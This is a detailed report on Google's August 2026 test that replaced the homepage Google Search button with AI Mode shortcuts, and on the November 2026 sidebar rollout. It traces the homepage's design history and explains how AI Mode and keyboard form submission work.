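# Google's August 2026 test of AI shortcuts in place of the homepage Search button

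## What was on Google's homepage before August 2026?

For most of its history, Google's homepage, google.com, has had a logo, a search box and, under the box, two buttons labelled "Google Search" and "I'm Feeling Lucky". In August 2026, some desktop users found the Google Search button replaced by shortcuts to AI tools, Tom's Guide reported in *After 25 years, Google's iconic Search button is disappearing for some users*. Google called this a small test. By then, the company had been adding AI controls to the page, one at a time, for a little over a year.

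### The two buttons

The Search button submits what the user has typed and opens a page of links and other results. Pressing Enter does the same. I'm Feeling Lucky skips the results page and opens the first site listed there. Sergey Brin, one of Google's two founders, explained the name to a radio reporter in 2007. He said that finding the one right page without offering any choice is an ambitious goal, so anyone who tries it has to feel a bit lucky.

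The "I'm Feeling Lucky" button was rarely used. The best figure for its use comes from *Are you feeling lucky?* (Newnam, 2007), a report on the American programme Marketplace. In it, Marissa Mayer, then the Google vice president responsible for the search page, said the button accounted for less than 1 percent of searches. Google co-founder Sergey Brin admitted that he rarely used it. The button also cost Google money, because people who skipped the results page never saw the advertisements there. Tom Chavez, head of a company that priced advertising space on web pages, estimated the loss at $110 million a year. Mayer said Google kept the button because a company can become "too dry, too corporate", and the button was a reminder that people with personalities worked there.

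The 1 percent figure is old, though later changes to the button are unlikely to have raised it. The other 99 percent includes everyone who pressed Enter, so the figure doesn't show how many people clicked the Search button.

### Changes before AI

Tom's Guide wrote that the homepage had "barely changed" in more than 25 years, and other reporters have said much the same. When Google added a camera icon to the search box in November 2022, Rajan Patel, a Google vice president of engineering, wrote in a post that the page "doesn't change often" (quoted in PetaPixel, *Google Adds Lens Image Search to Its Home Page*, 2022). But Mayer (2009), in *Now S-U-P-E-R-sized!*, described "a number of changes" over the page's first 11 years and called some of them large.

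The number of words on the page is one measure of those early changes. In *What comes next in this series?*, Mayer (2008) traced her use of this measure to the summer of 2000, when she was answering support mail and found a message containing only the number 37. The same person had sent others, including 33, 53 and "61, getting a bit heavy, aren't we?" Each had arrived on a day when she had launched a change to the homepage, and each number was the count of words on it. The first homepage, in 1999, had 13 words, so the page had grown to nearly five times that length and then shrunk again within about a year. By 2008 it was down to 28 words, and Google's founders held it there. They let Mayer add a privacy link that July only if another word came off, so she removed "Google" from the copyright line.

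In September 2009 Google enlarged the search box and the text in it. That December it released a homepage that loaded with only the logo and the box, and the rest faded in when the visitor moved the mouse, as Silicon Republic described in *Google's new homepage fades into focus* (2009). Google had tried about ten versions first. Some also hid the search buttons until the fade-in, and those did worst on what Mayer called "user happiness metrics", according to the Google post quoted by the search-industry blog Search Engine Roundtable. Those versions are only a loose precedent for the August 2026 test, because the buttons returned when the visitor moved the mouse and nothing else took their place.

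A much bigger change came in September 2010 with Google Instant, which showed results as the user typed and updated them with each letter. Tom's Hardware headlined its report *Google Ditches the Old Search Button and Puts ''Suggestions'' on Steroids*. The I'm Feeling Lucky button still appeared when the page loaded, but results covered it at the first keystroke, which made it "impossible to use", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google Instant* (2010). Google moved the function to a link in the list of suggestions, and Search Engine Roundtable's *What Is Missing In Google Instant Search?* listed this change among the losses. In 2012 Google gave the little-used button other "emotions", and eWeek's *Google Now Feeling More Than Just Lucky* (2012) called it an "also-ran". By September 2016 the button had stopped working properly even for people who had switched Instant off. Clicking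 it led to the results page or somewhere else, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's I'm Feeling Lucky Button Stops Working* (2016). Google eventually removed Instant to bring desktop search into line with phones, which by then accounted for more than half of all searches, according to Search Engine Land's *Google has dropped Google Instant Search*.

"Barely changed" accurately describes how the page looked before anyone used it, but not how it worked. Tom's Guide describes 25 years of typing a query, clicking Google Search and getting a page of results, but for several of those years results appeared without users having to submit the query.

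### AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini

Gemini is Google's family of AI models, which are trained systems that generate text and other material. Google also has a separate chatbot app called Gemini. AI Overviews and AI Mode are features of Google Search that run on Gemini models.

An AI Overview is a generated summary, with links, at the top of a results page. Google launched the feature in May 2024 at I/O, its annual developer conference (Reid, 2025, *AI in Search*). Google's systems add an overview without the searcher asking for one, but only when they determine that a generated response would help.

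Searchers choose to open AI Mode. It runs several searches at once and answers a question with generated text and links, and the searcher can ask follow-up questions. It shows a plain set of web results only when Google's systems have too little confidence in a generated answer. According to Google, AI Overviews led to AI Mode because people liked the overviews but could not tell when one would appear, and some were trying to get more AI responses (Marini, 2025, *A closer look inside AI Mode*).

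Google launched AI Mode on 5 March 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils Expanded AI Overviews and Experimental AI Mode*. It began as an experiment in Labs, where people can opt in to unfinished features. Google's *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode* says that subscribers to the paid Google One AI Premium plan were invited first, and that a custom version of Gemini 2.0 produced the answers. According to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), AI Mode opened to everyone in the United States on 20 May 2025 and to people in more than 40 other countries that October. Google said in May 2026 that over a billion people used it each month.

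The two features are now less distinct, because since May 2026 searchers worldwide have been able to type a follow-up question under an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode. The difference still matters on the homepage. An AI Overview needs no control there because it appears with the results page whether or not the searcher wants it. AI Mode does need an entry point, and most of Google's homepage changes from 2025 onwards tried out different places for one.

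### How AI controls reached the page

The earliest design on record was never released to the public. At the end of January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the broadcaster CNBC reported that Google was having employees test possible responses to it, including a new desktop search page. According to Engadget's summary of the report, *Google's experimental ChatGPT rivals include a search bot and a tool called "Apprentice Bard"*, five suggested questions replaced the I'm Feeling Lucky button on the experimental homepage. A second summary, Search Engine Land's *Google testing new search design with AI answers over organic results*, also describes a small chat logo at the right-hand end of the search box. Typing a question brought up a generated answer in a grey bubble, then follow-up questions, then the usual links. Neither summary mentions the Search button being moved or removed.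 Both rely on CNBC's reporting, and Google's spokesperson confirmed only that the company was testing its AI technology internally. Still, the design has much in common with what Google released later, including the position of the logo.

The first publicly visible test came in May 2025, shortly before AI Mode opened to the whole United States. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests AI Mode Button On Google Search Box* (2025) carried users' screenshots on 12 May of two designs, both of which kept the Search button. In one, an AI Mode button replaced I'm Feeling Lucky beside the Search button, according to The Express Tribune's *Google tests 'AI mode' on search homepage, replaces 'I'm feeling lucky' button* (2025). The other had the AI Mode button inside the search box and, as Schoon noted in *Google tests replacing iconic 'I'm Feeling Lucky' with AI Mode button*, left both old buttons in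 place. Some versions had a rotating rainbow border.

A Google spokesperson told The Verge that this test was "just one of many experiments". The people who saw it belonged to Labs, and Google had earlier said that such tests would reach a "small percentage" of users in the United States, as Android Authority reported in *One of Google's most iconic Search features may be getting canned* (2025). Google tested only one of the two designs further. On 11 June it began another Labs test with the button inside the search box, to the right of the microphone and camera icons. Clicking the button opened AI Mode's own page if the box was empty, or sent the query to AI Mode instead of ordinary search if the user had already typed one (PPC Land, 2025).

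On 1 July, Google gave AI Mode the most prominent spot on its homepage, but as an advertisement rather than a control. According to *Google's Bold Homepage Takeover* (Rathod, 2025), an animated promotion appeared where Google usually puts its Doodle, the decorated logo that marks holidays and anniversaries.

Google released the button later that month. Search Engine Land's *Google homepage search box rolling out AI Mode button* found it at the right of the search box in Chrome and Microsoft Edge, with and without a Google account signed in. In Safari it appeared only with an account signed in, which is consistent with a gradual rollout. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Button Now On Home Page Search Box* (2025) reported on 21 July that Patel had confirmed the release. "Yup, just rolled it out on google.com," he wrote, in a reply quoted by The Keyword's *Google rolls out AI Mode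 button on its homepage*. Chrome's new tab page got the same button that week. Both old buttons stayed, including I'm Feeling Lucky, which the earlier design would have removed.

In December 2025, Google replaced the magnifying glass at the left end of the search box with a plus sign, which opened a menu with two entries, "Upload image" and "Upload file". Search Engine Roundtable had reported the change by 3 December in *Google Search Bar Adds Upload Image/File That Goes To AI Mode* (2025), noting that anyone who attached a file and pressed search was taken to AI Mode instead of a results page. Android Authority's *Google Search has a subtle new way to push you toward AI* (2025) noted that the menu didn't mention AI Mode until after the upload, and that the camera icon in the same box also accepted uploads. That icon opens Google Lens, which looks for visually similar pictures, so the box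 now had two upload controls that did different things.

The better evidence suggests that the homepage's plus menu was a release, although Android Central called it a test in *Google's new 'Plus Button' simplifies AI-powered searches*. Li (2025), in *The Google Search homepage adds a 'plus' menu*, found it on every device checked on 15 December, including in private windows with nobody signed in. Li added a day later that it had rolled out in the United States and was spreading to other countries in English. Google said on 16 December that people "can now upload images or PDFs" from the search bar. A third menu entry, for AI Mode, does seem to have been a test at that stage, and Search Engine Roundtable saw it on some screens. AI Mode's own page already had a longer plus menu, and one of its entries, Create Images, appeared under the homepage's search box the following August.

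Just before Christmas, Google tested an animation that ran short phrases through a search box: "Research a topic", "Write something new", "Ask Google" and "Make a plan". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Bar Tests Teases For AI Mode With Animation In Box* (2025) reports seeing it in a new Chrome tab, which has a search box much like the one at google.com. The test is therefore sometimes counted among the changes to the homepage, though it was seen on a different page. It removed nothing. Writing and planning are jobs for a chatbot, and none of the four phrases mentions finding a website.

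Google introduced a redesigned search box on 19 May 2026, at its I/O conference. Its *A new era for AI Search* called the box the "biggest upgrade to our Search box in over 25 years". The box, previously a single line, now grows as the user types to fit long questions, and it offers AI-written suggestions that do more than complete the phrase. It accepts images, files, videos and open Chrome tabs as well as text. Google launched it as a release rather than a test, in every country and language where AI Mode was available. Search Engine Roundtable said Google had tested variations for a year beforehand. Google said searches would still produce a range of results. An NPR report carried by GBH, a public broadcaster in Boston, observed that the new box looked similar to the old one.

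9to5Google's *Google gets 'intelligent' Search box redesign, information agents, mini apps, & more* (2026) reported that the launch would also put shortcuts under the box to AI Mode, a spoken version of search and an image generator. This was probably the phone version, although it resembles the desktop layout that appeared three months later, in August. The article lists the plus menu's entries as Gallery, Camera and Files, which are terms typical of a phone. When the desktop shortcuts appeared, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Home Page Create Images, Ask About Files & Brainstorm Buttons* (2026) noted that most of these features were already in Google's mobile app.

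For a few days after I/O, the homepage also showed a block of panels below the search box, with news from the conference and tips on using AI Mode. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) collected surprised reactions to them from 22 May. By Memorial Day, 25 May, the American homepage had a holiday design instead.

The phrase "barely changed" is least accurate for the period just before Tom's Guide used it. From July 2025 to May 2026, Google put an AI Mode button in the search box, replaced the magnifying glass with a menu that leads to AI Mode, and rebuilt the box around longer questions. The phrase is most accurate for the row of buttons under the box. Google had tested a replacement for I'm Feeling Lucky at least twice, once among its own staff and once in public. But the ordinary desktop homepage still had both of its old buttons in the summer of 2026, and none of the AI designs reported by then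 had changed the Google Search button.

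## What did the August 2026 test change, and who saw it?

The first reports of a homepage without the Google Search button appeared on Monday, 10 August 2026, on two sites that cover the search industry. According to the opening lines of Search Engine Watch's report, copied in Note's *Google's classic Search button is gone in a new AI-first homepage*, Google appeared to be testing a more AI-focused page for people not signed in to a Google account. Three AI shortcuts, Create images, Ask about files and Brainstorm, sat below the search box "instead of the usual Google Search button". Barry Schwartz, who runs the other site, Search Engine Roundtable, published a post there at 7:05 that morning, but could not yet tell whether Google was testing the shortcuts or releasing them.

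These two reports may overlap. Schwartz's post credits Khushal Bherwani, who had posted about the change on X earlier that morning. Bherwani has written for Search Engine Watch at least since then, as Bherwani's name is on several of the November stories listed in the site's *Everything we publish*. Bherwani's post and the Search Engine Watch report could therefore come from a single sighting. Schwartz saw the layout separately, and wrote later that day that he could "personally" replicate it.

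Within hours, a writer reported looking for the new page and not finding it, the first known case. Android Authority's *Google is testing Search without the 'Google Search' button* (2026), published at 10:17 am Eastern time, relayed the Search Engine Watch report and added that its writer still had the old page. The writer had tried different browsers, signing in and out, and a VPN, a service that makes a connection appear to come from another country. Digital Trends covered the story the same day and cautioned that only some logged-out visitors had the new layout, according to The Next Web's *Google is testing a homepage without a Search button*.

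Google confirmed the test later that day in a post on X by Robby Stein, its vice president of product for Search. Schwartz quoted the post in *Google confirms testing new buttons on home page*, on the news site Search Engine Land. Search Engine Watch ran a follow-up, *Google confirms new homepage buttons pointing to AI Mode*, and Android Authority updated its article at 5:20 the next morning. Later on 11 August, however, TechSpot's *Google is testing a new homepage that buries the search button* still said that Google had not "offered any word" on the page.

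### What Stein said

Stein called the change "a small test on desktop" meant "to help people find new things they can do with Search". He wrote that there was "No impact to how the core search box works" and that people could still type a question and press Enter as usual, which he said "is how most people search anyways!"

Stein called it a "small test" but did not say how many users were included. Android Authority paraphrased this as a test "with a small number of users", which is probably what he meant, but "small" could also mean that the test was short or that Google considered the change to the page minor.

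Neither of Stein's quoted sentences mentions the Search button. He described only what Google was adding. Schwartz did the same in a Search Engine Land article, which describes "new" and "additional" buttons but never mentions the loss of the old one. The evidence that the Search button was gone therefore comes from reporters and their screenshots. It is good evidence, since everyone who described the row under the box agreed that the button was gone. But Tom's Guide went too far in writing that Google was "very clear that removing the Search button is currently just a test", because Google was clear that there was a test but didn't mention the removal.

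The remark in brackets is the closest Google came to discussing the button. If most people press Enter, they would lose nothing they used. But Stein gave no figure, and "most" could mean 55 percent or 99 percent. Tom's Guide left the remark out when it quoted him, so its readers did not see the only part of his statement relevant to how much the button mattered.

### The page, control by control

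| Control | Ordinary desktop homepage | Tested homepage |
|---|---|---|
| Plus menu | Left end of the search box | Same place |
| Voice and Google Lens icons | Inside the search box | Still shown |
| AI Mode button | Inside the search box | Same place |
| Google Search button | Under the search box | Gone |
| I'm Feeling Lucky button | Under the search box | Still there in most reports, gone in one |
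| Create images, Ask about files, Brainstorm | Not under the search box | Under the search box |

The test put shortcuts to three tools on the homepage, where people could see them without opening a menu. Schwartz pointed out that all three tools were already in the plus menu, and that clicking any of the shortcuts opened AI Mode. Search Engine Roundtable noted that Google had not shown the shortcuts when it demonstrated its redesigned search box in May.

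Android Authority observed that, with the Search button gone, the page made "no explicit reference to searching the web". That description fits the page as it loaded, but the reports give much less detail about what happened once someone started typing. Google had already experimented with controls that appear only then. In January, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Tests Blue Send Button In Query Box* (2026) described a "Send" button that seemed to replace the AI Mode button as the user typed. Clicking it led to ordinary search results. The August reports neither mention a Send button nor rule one out, so Enter may not have been the only way to submit a search on the tested page.

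### Did I'm Feeling Lucky survive?

The I'm Feeling Lucky button probably stayed, at least in the version that Search Engine Watch saw. Search Engine Roundtable wrote that the AI shortcuts replaced both old buttons, but Android Authority, The Next Web, TechSpot, Tom's Guide and the technology site tbreak wrote that I'm Feeling Lucky was still there. TechSpot placed it at the bottom right of the search box.

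Five reports contradict one, but four of the five relayed Search Engine Watch, and Tom's Guide gives no source for its description. The real disagreement is therefore between what Search Engine Watch saw and what Schwartz saw. Android Authority's article reproduced the Search Engine Watch screenshot, so its writer would have had to misread that picture to be wrong about the button.

Schwartz may have been imprecise when he wrote that both buttons had gone, as his later article on Search Engine Land does not repeat the claim. Or he may have had a different version of the page. There was more than one, since an update to his morning post credits Marie Haynes, another X user, with a screenshot that had more buttons under the search box.

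The sources also disagree about whether AI Mode was one of the shortcuts that replaced the Search button. Tom's Guide listed it first among them, but Search Engine Watch placed the AI Mode button inside the search box, and Schwartz listed it separately from the three shortcuts. The button had been in the box for over a year by then, since the release that Search Engine Roundtable covered in July 2025, so it was not a replacement. The mistake may have come from how Search Engine Watch checked the page. According to tbreak, it tried four "entry points", the three shortcuts and AI Mode, which a hurried reader could easily have taken for four new buttons. Some accounts also wrongly implied that the AI Mode button was new to the box.

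### Signing in and out

Search Engine Watch first found the layout in the ordinary release of Chrome while signed out. When its tester signed in, the three shortcuts disappeared and the usual two buttons came back. Signing out restored the shortcuts. The AI Mode button stayed in the search box throughout.

Create images was rather awkward to use because it required visitors to sign in before it would generate anything, and signing in removed the shortcut from the homepage. Anyone who went back to google.com to use it again would have had to look for it in the plus menu. Ask about files and Brainstorm worked without an account, and Google did not explain why only Create images needed one. The Next Web guessed that the reason was cost, since generating pictures is more expensive than reading an uploaded file.

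The only limit Stein gave for the test was "on desktop". Several reports also describe it as limited to signed-out users, but that is an inference from what happened on Search Engine Watch's screens. tbreak took the disappearing shortcuts as a sign that Google was targeting anonymous visitors, to show them AI features before they had an account. The Next Web also thought the choice "looks deliberate", reasoning that Google knows least about signed-out visitors and that they are the most likely to be trying out a competitor.

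They may be right, but the tester may instead have switched test groups by signing in. Websites commonly assign signed-out visitors to test groups using an identifier stored in the browser, and signed-in visitors using their account. If Google did this here, signing in could have moved the tester into a group without the shortcuts, while other signed-in users still had them. A sighting by someone who was signed in would help tell the two explanations apart. No report describes one, but Schwartz did not mention in his post whether he, Bherwani or Haynes was signed in.

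Being signed out was certainly not enough to get the new page. Android Authority's writer tried that too, and still had the old one.

### Browsers and countries

After seeing the layout in Chrome, Search Engine Watch also found it in Microsoft Edge and in Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. Finding it in all three would be surprising for a small test if Google was choosing each browser separately. All three are built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, so these results give little indication of what Safari or Firefox users would have seen.

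The reports only partly support The Next Web's conclusion that "Location, browser and session all appear to matter". Signing in and out was the only action that anyone said changed the page. Nobody described a computer on which one browser had the shortcuts and another did not, and Android Authority's writer changed both browser and apparent country without any effect. But a VPN is an imperfect check on location, because it changes the address a connection seems to come from but not the language settings or the browser's stored history, and Google could have used any of these to choose who was in the test.

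None of these reports names a country where someone saw the new page. The closest is tbreak, which said the layout's availability in the United Arab Emirates was not confirmed.

### What Google left unsaid

Stein's post did not give the share of users in the test, the countries and languages it covered, when it had started or how long it would last. The sightings show only that it had started by the morning of 10 August.

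He did not say how Google would judge the result, either. Helping people "find new things" suggests that Google would count how many people clicked the shortcuts, but it could also have measured whether they came back to the tools later or searched less. He also did not mention the version with extra buttons or say how many versions there were.

It is unclear why Google removed the Search button in the August 2026 test and apparently kept the little-used I'm Feeling Lucky button. The AI Mode button that Google tested in the same row in May 2025 replaced I'm Feeling Lucky instead. Stein's only comment related to this choice is that most people press Enter.

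He also left open whether Google would keep the new page. In November, Mehta (2026) reported in *Google's homepage is losing its iconic 'Google Search' button* that a homepage without the button was starting to roll out globally.

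## Did Google keep the change?

Google probably kept the change, but its only known announcement about the new page didn't mention it. On 19 November 2026, the company said it was adding a sidebar to its desktop homepage worldwide. Several outlets then reported that the new page had the three AI shortcuts from the August test in place of the Search button. At least one person who had the new page still got the old one after signing out.

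No known report gives an end date for the August test. It may have run until the November release, or Google may have stopped it and come back to the design later. In October, the search-industry press was covering the sidebar instead.

### The sidebar before the announcement

The first known sightings of the sidebar were on the results page, not the homepage. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Testing AI Mode Left Sidebar On Main Google Search Results Page*, reported the test on 14 October. AI Mode pages already had the sidebar on the left, and the test added it to ordinary results pages. It held a small Google logo, the user's chat history, a way to start a new AI Mode chat and the settings icon.

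By the end of October, enough people had the sidebar for complaints to appear. *Google Search's new left sidebar is driving desktop Chrome users crazy* (Cubbins, 2026) reported them on 29 October. Schwartz began seeing the sidebar around then and wrote on X on 30 October that it was "not fully rolled out".

### Two tests that took AI Mode away

During the same weeks, at least two people lost AI Mode controls they would normally have had. X user Len Raleigh opened Google in a private Chrome window and found no AI Mode button in the homepage search box. Raleigh still had the button on other machines and in other sessions, and concluded that this was "just a test". *Google Testing Removing AI Mode From Search Bar* (Schwartz, 2026) reported the sighting on 3 November. Schwartz could not reproduce it, but presumed that Google was hiding the button from a tiny group of searchers to compare them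 with everyone else.

Another X user, Glenn Gabe, found that the results page was missing the AI Mode tab at the top and the "Ask anything" box for follow-up questions under an AI Overview. He wondered whether Google was "really testing removing AI Mode". Schwartz (2026), in *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again*, published the screenshots on 13 November and again could not reproduce what they showed. Schwartz wrote that some people suspected Google was measuring the effect on its advertising income, but that it might equally have been a routine test in which Google hides a feature from some users.

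Schwartz quoted no one from Google in either article, and each sighting came from a single person. The screenshots are good evidence that versions without these controls existed, but they don't show how many people had them. If Google was considering pulling back from AI Mode, it did not say so publicly. Six days after the second report, it announced a new way into AI Mode from the homepage.

### What Google announced on 19 November

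Robby Stein, the Google vice president who had confirmed the August test, made the announcement in a post on X. He described "a collapsible sidebar" that was new "on the Google desktop homepage globally" and would let people find and return to their recent AI searches. He wrote that people were bringing more questions to Search that "aren't just one and done", and that "in testing, this sidebar made a big difference" in helping them make progress and keep exploring the web.

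Schwartz (2026) covered the post that afternoon in *Google Officially Rolls Out Collapsible Sidebar On Search* and treated the new feature as the sidebar he had reported in October. He had been using it for three weeks and didn't much like it, but he thought it might lead people to make more queries.

Stein did not mention the Search button, the AI shortcuts or anything else under the search box. He also did not explain what Google had measured or how big "a big difference" was. "Globally" indicates where Google was releasing the sidebar, but not how quickly. Unlike in his August post, he gave no assurance that ordinary searching would work as before. Mehta's statement that the core search function "should remain unaffected" was Mehta's own assessment.

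The sidebar works much like a chatbot's history panel. Лазовский described it from Google's demonstration in *Google превращается в ChatGPT*, on the Russian site Lifehacker. Clicking a grey strip at the left of the page opens a panel of recent AI Mode conversations, with buttons for starting a new one, searching the history and connecting notebooks from Gemini Notebook, another Google service. A notebook gathers research into a project with its own sources and instructions. Its contents are the same in AI Mode, the Gemini app and Gemini Notebook, but conversations from the other two services do not appear in AI Mode's history.

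The panel's usefulness depends on the user's account settings. According to Лазовский, people who don't let Google save their history can still use AI Mode, but they can't go back to earlier searches. Users can delete one chat or all of them, although some records may stay in Google's activity log for up to 24 hours. Google also warned that it may use saved conversations to show advertisements and improve its models, depending on the settings. It does not train generative AI on sources added directly to notebooks.

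### What reporters described

Three of the November reports described a page without the Search button: Mehta's article in Android Authority; *SEARCH SHAKEUP* in The Yeshiva World, a Jewish news site based in New York; and Kárník's (2026) Czech article, *Domovská stránka Googlu přišla o tlačítko hledání*. The table compares them with two reports that covered only the sidebar.

| Report | Date | Sidebar | Search button | Release or test? |
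|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz | 19 November | Yes | Not mentioned | Release |
| Лазовский | 20 November | Yes | Not mentioned | Release |
| Mehta | 20 November | Yes | Being phased out | Release |
| The Yeshiva World | 23 November | Yes | Gone for some users | Test |
| Kárník | 27 November | Yes, for signed-in users | Gone | Release |

In all three reports of a missing Search button, its replacements were buttons for making images, asking about files and brainstorming, the same three tools as in August. Mehta and The Yeshiva World wrote that the "I'm Feeling Lucky" button was still there, and Mehta added "for now".

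Other coverage was split in the same way. Gerke announced in a German headline, *Google schafft den klassischen Suchbutton ab*, that Google was abolishing the classic search button. But Hesse (2026) led with the worldwide sidebar in *Google Suche erhält weltweit eine neue Seitenleiste für KI-Suchen*, as did Slashdot's *Google Is Putting AI Chats Right On the Homepage* (2026). Slashdot quoted a passage from The Verge about the homepage changes that covers the AI Mode button and the redesigned search box, but not the loss of the Search button.

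These omissions are only weak evidence that the button survived. The reporters were covering a sidebar announcement, and Schwartz had also left the button's removal out of one of his August articles.

The evidence that the button had gone is also weaker than the number of reports suggests. Mehta quoted Stein's post in full, but the post does not describe the changes under the search box, and Mehta gave no other source for them. Kárník wrote a week later and listed the same three tools in the same order, so the Czech article may draw on earlier coverage. The best evidence is a report, relayed by The Yeshiva World, that a reporter for the technology site CNET had come across the redesign in use.

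So some people had a homepage without the Search button in November. Google was probably releasing this layout rather than still testing it, though this is less certain. The main evidence is that reporters described the shortcuts and the sidebar as parts of one new page, and Google had announced a worldwide release of the sidebar. But Google could have released the sidebar to everyone while still testing the shortcuts on some users.

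Four days after Stein's post, The Yeshiva World called the changes "a limited test" and wrote that Google had not announced when, or whether, all users would get the redesigned homepage. This was out of date about the sidebar but still accurate about the Search button and the shortcuts, since Google had announced nothing about either.

### Was Stein talking about the August test?

Mehta suggested that the test Stein called a success might have been the one in August. Kárník went further and wrote that Stein had confirmed the change to the page and that Google was releasing the new look after a successful test.

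Stein's words do not support either account. He credited "this sidebar" with the difference, but none of the August reports describes a sidebar. The Next Web and others described the August layout as being for signed-out users, who would have had little use for a panel of saved AI searches. The sidebar test that reporters saw began in October at the latest. Kárník's timing also fits October better. According to the Czech article, the new look had been in testing for "the last several weeks", but the August test had started more than three months earlier.

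A weaker argument supports Mehta. Google had the August test results when it decided what to do with the shortcuts, and it would be odd to release a design that had done badly. So if the release is real, the test probably didn't go badly by whatever measure Google used. But this is an inference from Google's behaviour, and Stein never said it. Google may also have run an unreported test of the shortcuts and the sidebar together in the autumn.

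### Did signed-in users lose the button too?

According to The Yeshiva World, the CNET reporter saw the redesign only while signed in to a Google account, and signing out brought back the familiar page. Search Engine Watch found the reverse in August, when signing in restored the Search button.

Kárník's Czech article differs again, describing the missing button and the three shortcuts as part of the new page in general, with a sidebar added for signed-in users. That would make sense as a finished design, because a signed-out visitor has no account history to list. But the CNET reporter's signed-out page still had the old layout, which doesn't match Kárník's description unless the release was still rolling out when the reporter looked.

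The CNET sighting shows that the layout was not limited to signed-out users in November. It doesn't settle whether Google was aiming the August shortcuts at signed-out visitors or had merely put accounts and browsers into test groups separately. Separate grouping would explain the CNET reporter's experience if the account was in the new group and the browser was not. But Google may instead have widened the audience between August and November, or started the release with signed-in users because they had more use for the sidebar.

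### The AI Mode button becomes a switch

Google changed the homepage again on Wednesday 25 November. The AI Mode button in the search box previously only opened AI Mode, but each click now switches between AI Mode and ordinary Google Search, according to *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like* (Schwartz, 2026). Sachin Patel of Search Engine Watch, quoted by Schwartz, wrote that clicking the button opened a sidebar and showed suggested prompts "in a redesigned layout".

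Schwartz thought the switch resembled Pivot Search, a design Yahoo had announced earlier in November. He described the change as a rollout but quoted no statement from Google. He also did not say which countries had it or what happens to a half-typed query when someone switches. The same button now leads back to ordinary search, so AI Mode is easier to leave as well as to enter.

Kárník reported on 27 November that the Search button was gone and the new page was on its way to desktop users. This is the latest known report that discusses the button. Schwartz's article of 30 November is the latest known on the homepage's controls, but it does not mention the button. Nothing published in the first days of December appears to change Kárník's account. Google has still not said how many people have the page without the button, or whether it plans to bring the button back.

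## What happens when someone clicks a shortcut or presses Enter?

On the homepage without the Search button, all three AI shortcuts open AI Mode, while pressing Enter still opens an ordinary results page. The two routes overlap, since AI Mode builds its answers from pages that Google's ordinary search systems find, and the results page may start with an AI Overview.

### The three shortcuts

| Shortcut | What the visitor supplies | What AI Mode returns | Account needed in August |
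|---|---|---|---|
| Create images | A description, or a choice from suggested kinds of picture | A generated picture | Yes |
| Ask about files | A file and a question | A generated answer about the file | No |
| Brainstorm | A topic | A conversation | No |

Clicking Create images brought up a few suggested kinds of picture, according to Android Authority's August article. Google's image generator, Nano Banana, then makes the picture. Mehta also named Nano Banana in November. Having to sign in should be less of a problem on the November page, because at least one person had the shortcuts while signed in.

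The Next Web suggested cost as a reason for the sign-in requirement, but age could also explain it. As of June 2026, Google's help page for AI Mode limited "advanced image generation" to people aged 18 and over, and Google can't look up the age of a visitor who isn't signed in. That rule applied to Gemini 3 Pro, which users could choose in AI Mode instead of the default "Fast" model. Gemini 3 Pro also required a personal Google account and had a daily limit, though people who reached it could upgrade to a paid plan. Google didn't specify the limit and warned that it could change with demand. It is unclear whether the shortcut used this model, so the age rule and limit may not have applied.

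The "Ask about files" shortcut needs a file as well as a question. tbreak called it the most useful of the three shortcuts and said visitors attach the file with the plus sign in the search box before submitting a question. The shortcut therefore seems to lead to an upload control that was already on the page.

The reports don't list which file types the shortcut accepts. Google's help page gives instructions for images and PDFs, so someone with a word-processor document would be safest saving it as a PDF first. The page gives no size limit.

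Reporters described Brainstorm the least clearly of the three shortcuts. Android Authority wrote only that it "seems to be" a way to start an exchange with Google's AI about any topic. Reporters said Brainstorm used Gemini but didn't specify the model. Signed-out visitors could not have chosen Gemini 3 Pro under the June rules, so the Fast model probably generated their responses.

Schwartz observed that the tools were already in the plus menu, but Google's documentation supports this for only two of them. *Use AI Mode in Chrome* lists Create Images, Canvas and Deep Search among the tools in the equivalent menu on Chrome's new tab page, but not Brainstorm. The homepage's menu may have had an extra entry, or Brainstorm may be AI Mode with an opening prompt. In that case, anyone could get much the same result by opening AI Mode and asking for ideas.

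### How AI Mode answers a question

AI Mode starts by turning one question into several searches that run at the same time, a technique Google calls "query fan-out". In an example from Google's guide for website owners, someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might also search for "best herbicides for lawns", "remove weeds without chemicals" and "how to prevent weeds in lawn".

The second of those searches could find a good page about pulling weeds by hand that ranks poorly for the original question, in which the person never mentioned chemicals. But fan-out depends on predicting what the person wants to know, and a bad prediction would bring in pages that don't help.

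Next, Google's ordinary ranking systems find relevant, up-to-date pages in its index, the stored copy of the web that it searches. Google's systems then review those pages and generate an answer with links to pages that support it. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, is meant to make answers more accurate and current than a model would produce from its training alone.

A page can appear in these answers only if Google has indexed it and can show it in ordinary search with a snippet, the short extract under a link. The site must also be included in generative AI features in Search Console, Google's service for website owners.

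Nikola Todorovic, a director in Google Search, described the same sequence on a podcast and said that AI Overviews use fan-out too, according to Search Engine Journal. The additional searches are new, but the ranking behind them is largely the same, since Google's guide says its core ranking systems do the retrieving. Search Engine Journal's conclusion that Google was running "an entirely separate retrieval layer" on top of its traditional ranking is therefore misleading if it means a separate search engine.

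AI Mode can give a wrong answer even when the web pages it draws on are accurate. Google warns that it may misinterpret web content or miss context, and advises people to open the links, check other search results and ask the question in more than one way.

The answer may also depend on who is signed in. Adults who have turned on search history and personalised recommendations can get suggestions based on their earlier activity in Search and Maps. They can choose to connect Gmail and Google Photos as well.

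### Why Enter works without a Search button

Pressing Enter can submit a form even if it has no visible button. A form is a group of fields and buttons whose contents the browser sends to a website together. The rule is in WHATWG's *Form control infrastructure*, a chapter of the standard for HTML, the language of web pages.

If a form has a submit button, pressing Enter in a text field normally makes the browser act as if the user had clicked that button. If there are several submit buttons, the browser uses the first one in the page's code, which the standard calls the "default button". hidde.blog's *Form events when submitting with keyboard* points out that pressing Enter therefore also runs any code the site has attached to a click on that button.

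If a form has no submit button, pressing Enter submits it only when it has a single one-line field. One-line fields include those for text, searches, email addresses, passwords, dates and numbers. A simple search form with one box therefore works without a button.

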